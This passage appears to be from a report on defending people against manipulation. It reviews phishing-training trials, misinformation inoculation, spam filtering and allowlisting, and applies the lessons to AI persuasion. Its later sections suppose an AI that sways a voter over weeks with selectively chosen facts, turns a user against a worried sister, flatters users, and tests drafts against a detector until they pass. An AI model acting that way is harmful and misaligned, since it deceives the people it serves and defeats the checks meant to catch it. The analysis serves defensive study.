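A friend can catch a chatbot's mistake only if they know what to look for. Teaching people this is the closest equivalent defenders have to a software patch. The best evidence on whether it works comes from phishing, where employers have trained very many people and can count how many still click on phishing links.

Employers usually start by sending their own staff a simulated phishing email. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that reveals the trick and explains how to spot the next one. This is called embedded training, and it is based on the idea that people learn best just after making a mistake. Selling this training is a multibillion-dollar business, and the US health department recommends monthly simulations for all but the smallest healthcare organizations.

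### Why click rates mislead without a control group

Employers often judge phishing training by whether fewer people click over time. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, shows how unreliable this measure is. The study tested ten lures, the stories that tempt people to click, at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June would see clicks fall by more than 90% even if nobody had learned anything.

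Rozema and Davis (2025) point out in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* that an organization with a target click rate of around 2% may be able to reach it by deliberately sending lures that are easy to spot.

Comparing employees who saw the training page with employees who didn't is no better. Only people who click see the page, so the trained employees have all fallen for at least one lure, while many of the others never have. In a fair test, before anyone clicks, researchers randomly choose which employees will see a training page, then send both groups the same lures.

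Many earlier studies were small, and many reported gains. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists training experiments with between 36 and 892 participants. In one with 36 people, embedded training improved performance. In another with 40 people, a game helped but standard training materials did not. Ho and colleagues suspect that such results depend on willing volunteers. In one laboratory study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training, while employees who click on a link at work usually have other things to do.

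### What happened in the workplace trials

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested embedded training for 15 months at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a training page if they fell for one, for example by entering a password, while the other half saw no training page. A specialist firm designed the page following published advice, and employees could close it at any time.

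The half with the training page clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often. One reason may be that the page reassured people. Among the questionnaire respondents who remembered it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, and the researchers did not settle on an explanation.

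The San Diego trial had a slightly better result. It covered 19,789 employees, randomly assigned to five groups, over eight monthly rounds in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, each in a general version or one about the email they had just clicked on. For some of the lures, the table gives the share of employees who clicked.

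| Lure | No training | Range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrollment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |
| All ten lures, weighted equally | 13.8% | 11.9–12.2% |

On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. After adjusting for differences such as which lures people received, Ho and colleagues estimate that training made an employee 9.5% less likely to click, which is far less protection than a good patch gives. The true benefit could be a little larger, because an unexplained error message may have made some people in the control group suspicious too.

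More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Each round of lessons also missed most of the people who would need them, because typically only about a tenth of recipients clicked in any one round, while 56% of all employees clicked at least once during the trial.

UC San Diego Health also requires a longer security course every year. Employees who had recently taken it were about as likely to click a phishing link as those who had taken it many months earlier. If the course's lessons faded over the year, as earlier research on security knowledge would suggest, the recent students should have done better. This doesn't prove that the course is useless, because the trial had no group that never took it.

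Rozema and Davis tested training given before simulated phishing emails at a US financial technology firm. They studied 12,511 participants in three groups. One group watched lectures and took a quiz, another did the same and then practiced on sample emails, and the third received no training until after the trial. Each participant then got one simulated phishing email. About 10.6% of the lecture group clicked, compared with 10.4% of those who also practiced and 9.8% of those with no training. None of these differences was statistically significant.

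Regulations required the firm to train nearly everyone, so the untrained group had only 462 people. Its click rate could easily be off by two or three percentage points by chance, so the trial could have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. But the results make a large average benefit unlikely.

### The case for interactive training

Some results are more favorable. Among San Diego employees assigned to interactive exercises, those who had completed at least one were 19% less likely to click on a later lure than those who hadn't. But these employees chose to complete the exercise, and people who patiently answer questions about phishing may be more careful with email anyway.

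Ho and colleagues reply that if carefulness explained the whole difference, employees who completed a static page should also have done better than those who didn't, and they did not. This is some evidence that the exercise taught people something. But employees had to answer every question to complete the exercise, and only had to reach the end and click a button to complete a static page. Those who completed the exercise could therefore have been more careful people than those who completed a static page.

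Comparing the groups as randomly assigned avoids this problem, and the interactive exercises then show no visible advantage. With the ten lures weighted equally, the average click rates were 11.9% and 12.1% for the two interactive groups and 12.0% and 12.2% for the two static ones. An exercise might still help people who finish it, but an employer has to account for employees who close it without finishing.

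Rozema and Davis also found a hint that training helps against the hardest lures, which look most like ordinary work email and contain the fewest mistakes. The effect of training was nine to ten points more favorable on hard lures than on easy ones. However, training seemed to increase clicks on easy lures, and only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard one if the firm spread the lures evenly. The result deserves another test with a larger control group.

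In a 2025 poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis wrote that interactive training raised the reporting of suspicious emails by 37% compared with the control group. According to the poster's abstract, the sample was about 4,000 people at a financial technology firm. In their full paper, the reporting rates were 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% without any training, a difference that chance could explain.

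### Lessons, reminders and people who keep clicking

If employees don't read the training page, any benefit may come from being caught. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of the training content from the effect of being caught. Over six weeks, a Swiss company sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees. Some saw a training page when they entered their password on the fake site. Others saw no page but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. Employees in a control group never learned that they had failed.

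Among the 127 people in the control group who fell for at least one email, ten fell for all three. Only one of the 151 people in the training group and two of the 136 who received warnings did so. The warnings worked about as well as the lessons, which suggests that people mainly needed a reminder. In interviews, most of those who had failed repeatedly said they hadn't read the training page, and some who had read it said they already knew what it contained. They had been busy and hadn't been thinking about phishing.

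The company also required people who failed twice to take the training, and promised some employees a box of chocolates for reporting phishing. Neither measure had a detectable benefit. Every reminder the researchers tested came with either a lesson or a threat to involve a manager, so the threat may account for part of the reminders' effect.

A reminder effect could partly explain why this trial had more encouraging results than the 15-month one. Three emails in six weeks keep phishing in people's minds, while eight emails over more than a year give them time to forget. A reminder effect wouldn't explain why the training page in the longer trial made people more susceptible to phishing.

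Employers also want to know whether people who click repeatedly have failed to learn or were more vulnerable to begin with. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on a lure 20% of the time if they had clicked on the previous one, and 9% of the time if they hadn't. After adjusting for lasting differences between people, such as their jobs and general carefulness, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click raised the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. At the lower estimate, lasting differences account for most of the repeat clicking.

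People who clicked on one phishing lure were more likely to click on another, especially if the two were similar. A click raised the chance of clicking again by about 4 percentage points if the lures shared no persuasive features, such as urgency or authority, and by about 11 points if they shared all of them. Some people seem to be vulnerable to a particular kind of message, and one lesson doesn't change this.

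The increase nearly disappeared after training pages that combined an emotional or simple message with clear encouragement to report suspicious emails. This is promising, but everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the university had no untrained group for comparison. The pages also came with different lures, and 17 campaigns are too few to rule out other explanations.

These results support giving extra protection to people who click often, for example by limiting what an intruder could do with their accounts. Protecting only them would be a mistake, because more than half of the employees in San Diego eventually clicked on something.

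### When one click is enough

The value of a two-point improvement depends on how many failures the attacker needs. Suppose a criminal sends a phishing email to 50 employees, each of whom clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

If training cuts the click rate from 10% to 8%, this chance falls only from 99.5% to 98.5%. The last column of the table assumes that a second defense, such as a security key that doesn't work on a fake website, stops 99% of the attacks that get a click.

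| Click rate | Average number of clicks | Chance of at least one click | Chance that an attack succeeds despite the second defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| 8% | 4 | 98.5% | 3.9% |
| 1.4% | 0.7 | 51% | 0.7% |

If a single click lets the criminal into the network, this training is almost useless. Even a click rate of 1.4%, about what Verizon reported for email exercises, would give the criminal an even chance of getting in. With the second defense in place, training again lowers the risk by one percentage point, but that is now a fifth of the remaining risk. The second defense alone cuts the risk by about 95 points, far more than the training does.

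The average matters more when each failure does separate harm. If a scammer reaches 50,000 bank customers and the share who fall for it drops from 10% to 8%, a thousand fewer people lose money. The same is true of votes in an election. Training that couldn't have saved Arup could therefore still be worth offering to the public, if it costs little and takes little time.

### Using employees to detect attacks

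The same arithmetic can help the defender, who may need only one person to report the attack. Employees at the financial technology firm reported 9.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 50 recipients reports an attack is 99.4%. The security team can then delete the email from the other inboxes, including those of people who would have clicked.

The company in the 15-month trial gave employees a button for reporting suspicious messages. About a tenth of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 employees, the company would receive 8 to 25 reports, the first very probably within five minutes.

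In the last five months of the trial, the reports would also have let the company detect 252 large, real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails. About two-thirds of the reports were correct, and a second automatic check dealt with most of the mistakes, so staff had to examine only one or two emails a day. Employees kept reporting throughout the trial.

A report has to arrive early enough to prevent clicks. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 lures that received both clicks and reports, and nine were reported before anyone clicked. Their breakdown by training group is hard to use because the abstract and the results section give different ranges. A report that comes after the first click can still prevent later ones.

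The company also placed warnings on some of the simulated emails, which reduced clicks much more than training did in any of these trials. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while a group of the same size that saw short warnings clicked 1,427 times. A longer warning that explained what looked suspicious was no better than a short one. But this was an unusually easy test for warnings because the company put them only on its own fake emails, so employees never saw false alarms, which might have taught them to ignore later warnings.

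### Inoculation against misinformation

An email either comes from the claimed sender or it doesn't, so a trainer can tell an employee exactly what they got wrong. A misleading political video is harder to judge, and a trainer who says which claims are false may seem to be taking sides. Inoculation, also called prebunking, is meant to avoid this by teaching people about manipulation techniques. Trainers show people a weakened or explained example of a technique to help them resist it later. The name comes from psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in the 1960s that weak arguments could prepare people to resist strong ones, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease.

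In the game *Bad News*, the player runs a fictional disinformation campaign and learns to impersonate experts, stir up emotions and spread conspiracy theories. Its creators, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, first compared players' ratings of headlines before and after playing. Later experiments added a control group that played *Tetris*. People who had played *Bad News* rated misleading headlines as less reliable.

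Short videos can reach many more people. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos about techniques such as scapegoating, emotional language and false dilemmas, which present two options as if no others existed. They ran two of the videos as YouTube ads. Within a day, they asked some viewers and a control group to identify the technique in a headline, and 22,632 people answered. The videos improved recognition by about 5% on average and cost about five cents a view.

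A strength of this experiment is that it tested people in their ordinary surroundings. But viewers answered the question soon after the video and chose from several named techniques. The experiment didn't measure whether they believed or shared fewer false claims, or voted differently.

The effects also fade. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the benefit of *Bad News* lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly, but was no longer statistically significant after two months without testing. The repeated tests seem to have acted as reminders, much like the emails in the phishing trials. In larger experiments published in 2025, Maertens and colleagues found that texts and videos could still work after a month, that the effect of games faded faster, and that reminders designed to refresh people's memory helped.

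### Spotting a technique and judging the truth

A person who becomes suspicious of everything will believe fewer false headlines, but also fewer true ones. Suppose someone accepts 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before a lesson, and 60% and 30% afterward. An experimenter who tests only false headlines would call the lesson a success, even though the person is no better at telling true from false. Testing true headlines as well would reveal this, and is the closest thing researchers have to a regression test, which checks that a software change has not broken what already worked.

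Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalyzed several experiments with *Bad News* and a similar game, and found this kind of general suspicion. Players became more likely to call both true and false headlines false, and did not clearly get better at telling them apart.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, are more favorable. Chang Lu and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies and found that inoculation made people trust misinformation less and accurate information slightly more. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Two of Simchon's coauthors, van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, helped develop the method, so an independent check would be useful. Still, the result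 is good evidence that inoculation does more than spread distrust.

The meta-analyses don't establish what participants had learned to recognize. In many experiments, the messages are invented and only the unreliable ones contain a manipulation technique, so participants can answer correctly just by spotting the technique. In real news, emotional language can appear in true stories and be absent from false ones.

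Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) tested people's ability to notice manipulation separately from their ability to judge truth, in five experiments with 7,286 people. They used true and false headlines and varied whether each was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people notice it, but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. People did better at this when the video was combined with a prompt to think about accuracy, mostly because they believed more of the true headlines.

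Noticing a manipulation technique can still help, because someone who sees that a message is meant to frighten them can stop and think before reacting. But they need another way to find out whether the message is true.

### Long conversations with AI

None of these experiments tested whether training protects someone who talks to a manipulative AI for weeks. Embedded training depends on a clear moment of failure, such as a click, to trigger the lesson. There is no such moment when an assistant gradually changes a person's opinion of a political party. The trainer would also have to decide that the new opinion was a mistake, which the person might reasonably dispute.

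Inoculation doesn't require people to be fooled first, but it may teach them to recognize the wrong techniques. The AI systems that beat expert debaters argued with factual claims, so a video about scapegoating or emotional language would have done little to help their listeners. A lesson about checking facts would be more relevant, but a person can't check dozens of claims during one conversation.

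Inoculation traditionally includes warning people that someone will try to persuade them, but a warning clearly isn't enough, since the chatbots in the election experiments shifted the views of people who expected persuasion. The warning may have reduced the effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

Unlike a fixed phishing email, an AI can also adapt to what a user has learned. It can ask what they know about manipulation and then avoid those techniques. It could also use the training to discredit people who try to help. If a worried sister says that the user is spending too much time with the assistant, the assistant can point out that she is using emotional language, which the user has been taught to treat as a warning sign.

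Reminders seem more likely to carry over than detailed lessons, because they helped in both fields and don't require people to recognize a particular trick. A message during a long conversation could suggest taking a break or asking someone else before making a decision. The company that runs the assistant would usually control such messages, so they are a poor defense against manipulation by that company. People may also stop noticing a reminder that appears every day.

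Reporting works well against phishing partly because attackers send the same email to many people, so one report helps everyone who received it. An AI can have a different conversation with each user, so deleting one wouldn't protect anyone else. Reports could still help if they identify the assistant, because investigators can then test the model behind all those conversations. Users would first have to notice that something was wrong, as they did when ChatGPT became too flattering.

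## Filtering messages: the case of email spam

Reports from users help train the filters that keep spam, or unwanted bulk email, out of most inboxes. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 as spam, including scams, phishing and malware, but most people see only a small part of it. Spam filtering is probably the most successful attempt so far to stop unwanted messages before anyone reads them, so it is a natural model for filtering manipulation.

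### How a filter learns from sorted mail

Early filters used rules that looked for suspicious words. According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), words like "unsubscribe" also appear in legitimate email, and spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra". In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending about six months writing such rules. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives (legitimate messages flagged as spam).

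Graham had better results when he trained the filter on mail he had already sorted. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, had proposed this in 1998. The method is named after Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in light of new evidence.

Suppose a user has sorted 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the filter counts how many of each contain certain words.

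| Word | Spam messages with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Odds of spam, from this word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 200 | 10 | 20 to 1 |
| click | 400 | 100 | 4 to 1 |
| meeting | 10 | 200 | 1 to 20 |

A new message contains all three words. If half of the user's mail is spam, the odds start out even, and the filter multiplies them by the odds for each word: 20 × 4 × 1/20 = 4. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 that the message is spam, a probability of 80%. Without the word "meeting" they would be 80 to 1, or almost 99%.

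Graham's filter did the same calculation with probabilities. It took the 15 words in a message whose spam probabilities *p* were furthest from one half, and combined them as

$$P(\text{spam})=\frac{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15}}{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15}+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

The filter treats words as independent, although "prize" and "winner" often appear together. It therefore counts overlapping evidence twice, which makes its probabilities too extreme. Sahami and colleagues acknowledged that their probabilities were not very accurate, but a filter only has to put each message on the correct side of a threshold.

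The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a legitimate message is nine times as bad as receiving spam, the filter should discard only messages that are at least 90% likely to be spam. Graham used 90%, which fits his view that losing legitimate mail is about ten times worse for most users. At that threshold, the example message would reach the inbox. Sahami and colleagues used 99.9%, as if losing one legitimate message were as bad as receiving 999 pieces of spam.

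They trained their filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk but also discarded 6.6% of the legitimate mail. They then added phrases and other clues, such as the sender's type of address and the time the message arrived, since most junk came at night. The filter now caught 98.3% of the junk and lost no legitimate mail. The percentages imply that the test included only about 76 legitimate messages, so the true loss rate could still have been 3 or 4%.

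Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages, with no false positives. He had trained and tested it on his own mail, and he thought everyone should train their filters on their own mail too. For example, he often received email about the programming language Lisp, and no spam mentioned it, so his filter learned to treat the word as strong evidence that a message was not spam. He wanted email programs to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that people would train their filters as they deleted messages.

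### Spammers change the message, then the sender

Misspelling words doesn't help spammers get past a filter that learns. If "V1agra" appears only in spam, Graham's filter gives it a spam probability of 99%, while the correct spelling might also appear in a doctor's email.

Adding innocent words works better. In the example, one more word like "meeting" would cut the odds of spam from 4:1 to 1:5. But the spammer has to guess which words are innocent for a particular recipient. One spam message got past Graham's filter because it happened to mention Perl and Python, two programming languages that came up in his ordinary mail. He thought most other people's filters would have caught it. A filter shared by millions of users offers less of this protection, because a spammer can open an account and test messages against it.

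In the mid-2000s many spammers put their sales pitch in an image, which left filters few words to count. Filter makers began extracting text from images and recognizing pictures they had seen before. Spammers responded by distorting the letters and adding random dots, so that no two copies were the same.

Email providers also relied on the sender's reputation. They kept lists of machines that had sent spam and refused mail from them. To get around these lists, spammers used botnets, networks of other people's computers that they had infected and could control remotely.

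In 2008, researchers at the University of California infiltrated part of the botnet that the Storm worm had built. They received delivery reports from about 40,900 infected computers and found 81% of them on one widely used blacklist. Most were already on it when they received instructions to send spam, and those added later typically appeared within an hour and a half. Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages in Storm's largest campaign, partly because of such lists and partly because many addresses didn't exist.

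### Checking who sent a message

A blacklist of machines can't stop a spammer from writing a bank's address in the "From" line. Three standards deal with this kind of forgery:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks using a key published by the domain's owner.
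- DMARC requires the domain that passed one of these checks to match the one in the "From" line. It also lets the owner ask receiving servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

None of these checks shows that the sender is honest, since a spammer can buy a domain for a few dollars and authenticate every message correctly. But authentication ties each message to a domain that can gain a good or bad reputation, and it makes impersonating another domain harder.

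Domain owners were slow to adopt the standards. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) lists several surveys of the million most popular websites, which found SPF records on 37% to 54% of domains. As long as so much legitimate mail was unauthenticated, providers couldn't reject everything that failed the checks.

Large providers eventually used their size to force the change. In 2022 Gmail began requiring some form of authentication. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that its users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. He also announced rules, supported by Yahoo, for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024 these senders had to authenticate their mail properly, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep the share of messages that users reported as spam below a fixed limit.

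Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's figures for 2024, when Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion. Valimail, an authentication company, has an interest in this success. The figures measure whether senders followed the rules, rather than how much fraud the rules prevented. The number of unauthenticated messages falls when a newsletter starts signing its mail as well as when a spammer gives up. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail stepped up enforcement in November 2025, including by permanently rejecting some messages that break the rules.

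### Making spam less profitable

Graham expected filters to succeed because spammers send spam to make money. If few enough people saw and answered their messages, many spammers would stop.

The researchers who infiltrated Storm measured how close spammers were to that point. They changed the links in some of Storm's messages to lead to a harmless copy of the online pharmacy the botnet was advertising. The copy took no payments, so they counted each visitor who tried to check out as a sale.

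| Stage | Number of messages or people |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy messages sent in 26 days | 347.6 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12 million messages. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, while hiring someone to send that much spam would have cost more than $25,000 at the prices reported then. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the spam themselves, using computers they already controlled. They estimated that the whole botnet's pharmacy spam could earn about $3.5 million a year, although an estimate extrapolated from 28 orders could be far off.

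Storm's spam worked much more often when it requested something other than money. In another campaign, which promised people an electronic postcard to get them to install a program, about one message in 265,000 worked.

Spammers also needed a way to collect payments, and this turned out to be a weak point. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier finding by members of the same team, who made test purchases and found that just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in spam. A spammer could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank could take weeks, and the old one might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had held back to cover refunds.

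From 2010 onward, companies whose products spammers were counterfeiting had the sellers' bank accounts closed, which did not require anyone to recognize spam in an inbox. The companies made test purchases and identified the bank behind each sale with the help of the card networks. Visa also tightened its rules in 2011. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks over two years and found that a focused campaign had devastated credit card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful efforts against pharmacies had a smaller effect, although some sellers closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

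### Whether filters have held against AI

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI had written at least 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025, and about 14% of business email compromise, a more targeted kind of fraud (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

Voice&Data's *AI now behind majority of spam emails, new research finds* explains how the researchers made these estimates. They assumed that people had written all the email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used that email to train programs that detect AI-written text. Those programs may be wrong about individual messages, especially if people's writing has changed since then. Attackers seemed to use AI mainly to improve their wording and to produce several versions of the same message,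 which helps against filters that look for identical copies. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, was not worried about AI-written spam as long as it remained text.

Filters have improved too. Wen (2024) wrote in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new language model had enabled Gmail to block 20% more spam. Users reported 35% fewer scams during the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. Wen and Kumaran both wrote that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion messages a day, so up to 15 million would get through, or one for each of its 2.5 billion users about every five and a half months.

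These are Google's own figures, and Google can count only the failures it finds out about. A fraud that nobody recognizes or reports looks the same as ordinary mail. The evidence therefore suggests that filters have kept working against bulk spam, but there is much less evidence about how well they stop carefully targeted messages.

### Why filtering manipulation is harder

An AI system could chat with a voter for several weeks and gradually turn her against a candidate. It could learn what she cares about and tell her only true things, but leave out everything favorable to the candidate. This would be manipulation because it misleads her, but a filter for it would have several disadvantages compared with a spam filter.

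Email passes through the provider's servers before anyone reads it, and a large provider can see the same campaign arriving in thousands of inboxes. The voter's conversation with the AI may pass only through the company that runs the AI. That company could look for manipulation, but it might be the one manipulating her. If the AI contacts her through an encrypted messaging app, the app's owner carries the messages but can't read them.

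Spam filters also learn from an enormous number of labels, because most people can recognize spam at a glance. But people who have been manipulated usually don't know it, just as participants in the contest between AI and champion debaters were poor at noticing false claims. The voter might well rate her conversation as helpful, and a filter trained on her ratings would then learn to let similar conversations through.

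Spammers need to send huge numbers of messages, which raises their costs and makes them easier to detect. An AI persuader may need far fewer. In the contest with the debaters, the AI persuaded about half of the people who began as opponents, so about sixty such conversations could change as many minds as Storm's 350 million messages produced sales. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because some participants would have changed their answers anyway, and changing an opinion, unlike buying something, costs no money. A real persuader would also have to get people to talk to it first.

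That first contact might still require bulk messages, which filters could catch. But Graham argued that spammers can't avoid detection because they have to include their sales pitch, and he predicted that filters would eventually force them to send bland notes with little more than a link. An AI can leave out even the link, open with an innocent question, and save the persuasion until someone answers. Unlike a human spammer, it can chat with everyone who replies. Replying may also put the sender on the user's list of approved senders, since Graham suggested that such a list could include every address the user had ever written to.

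Spam filters' mistakes usually do little harm. A missed spam message takes a second to delete, and people can look for lost mail in the spam folder, but Graham warned that they stop checking it as filters improve. If a filter wrongly blocked an honest political argument, a voter might never learn that it existed, and the people making it would lose their chance to reach her. Failing to block a manipulative conversation could also do much more harm than letting through an advertisement. When both kinds of mistake do serious harm, moving the filter's threshold only exchanges one harm for the other.

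People also largely agree about what spam is, and where they disagree, each user can decide. A journalist may want press releases that someone else would delete. Letting each user decide doesn't work as well for manipulation. If a partisan labels every argument from the other side as manipulative, a personal filter will learn to remove those arguments. A common definition would avoid this, but someone would have to choose it for everyone.

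Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguishes cyberdefense from the defense of information by how readily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They generally agree when someone breaks into a server, but less often in disputes over information. Suppose an AI tells a voter a selection of true facts that count against a candidate. Her friends might think the AI is manipulating her, while the candidate's opponents might think it is telling her important truths. Checking each statement wouldn't settle the question, because they are all true. The friends would have to show which omitted facts she needed, and the opponents could reasonably disagree.

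The 2024 rules for bulk senders avoid much of this disagreement because they require senders to identify themselves and let people unsubscribe, whether or not their messages are true. Similar rules for AI systems could let a suspicious voter find out who is running the AI and easily end the conversation.

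## Choosing between approved sources and detection of bad content

A spam filter delivers every message it doesn't recognize as bad, a policy that security engineers call default permit. The opposite policy, default deny, blocks everything not approved in advance, and the list of approved programs or sources is called an allowlist. A bar that turns away a few known troublemakers uses default permit, while a private party with a guest list uses default deny. Default permit lets new kinds of attack through, and default deny turns away harmless newcomers.

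### Why a short list is easier to keep

The best-known argument for default deny is Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). Ranum, who designed early firewalls, put default permit first on the list. Under default permit, administrators used to turn off the few network services they knew were dangerous and allow everything else, so they had to close each newly discovered hole before attackers used it.

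The second idea Ranum called dumb was "enumerating badness", or trying to list everything harmful. A typical antivirus program of the time knew about 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. A list of those 30 would be much easier to maintain, and allowing only those programs to run would also stop viruses that nobody had seen yet. He had persuaded a client to protect a banking website this way. A device in front of the site compared each request with a complete list of correctly formed addresses and sent any that didn't match to a separate, locked-down server.

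Ranum also thought that training users was a kind of patching, and that if it were going to work, it would have worked already. But he expected younger workers to arrive with a healthy suspicion of phishing, so that within ten years hardly anyone in the technology industry would need training. The workplace trials support his doubts about training more than his prediction about younger workers.

Organizations now use default deny for programs, which they call "application control". The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, ranks it among the most effective ways to protect a computer. The agency warns against recognizing approved programs by file name, because anyone can rename a file. One better method is to check a program's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. Another is to approve everything digitally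 signed by a certain publisher.

Even so, the agency tells organizations to keep their antivirus software. It also recommends blocking a list of Microsoft programs that most allowlists approve by default but that intruders can misuse. A working allowlist therefore still needs some list of what to block.

### Cohen's theorem

Ranum objected that detection took too much work. Fred Cohen had already shown that perfect detection was impossible. Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs, and supposes that some detector, *D*, classifies every program correctly. An attacker then writes a program that runs *D* on itself. If *D* returns "virus", the program does nothing. If *D* returns "not a virus", the program infects other programs. Both answers are wrong, so no such detector can exist.

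Imperfect detectors can still be useful. Cohen pointed out that defenders can catch any particular virus, for example by looking for a first line that reads 1234567, but that its author can then evade them by changing the line to 123456. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) concludes that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice, even if nothing can work in theory.

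A detector can also avoid the contradiction by accepting one kind of mistake. If it calls every program a virus, it never misses a virus. Default deny does almost the same thing, blocking every program except those on the approved list.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to manipulation, because manipulation has no formal definition and a message can't run a detector on itself. But a manipulator with access to the detector can run it on the message and send only a draft that it clears, which takes little effort if an AI writes the drafts.

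### Why most alarms can be false

Detection can also produce mostly false alarms when manipulative messages are rare, even if attackers never adapt. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 manipulative messages and 49.5 harmless ones, so only 16% of its alarms are right. Expecting 95% of them to be right is the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare manipulative messages are.

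If *b* is the share of messages that are manipulative, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.95\,b}{0.95\,b+0.05\,(1-b)}$$

| Manipulative messages per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 340 | 323 | 33 | 91% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

Nearly half of all email is spam, which is one reason spam filters can be so reliable. Manipulation is probably much rarer among messages from people the recipient knows.

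When manipulation is rare, catching more of it barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector caught all ten manipulative messages instead of 95% of them, that share would rise only from 16% to 17%. To raise it to half, the detector's designers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a system caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm system by the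 time half its alarms were false.

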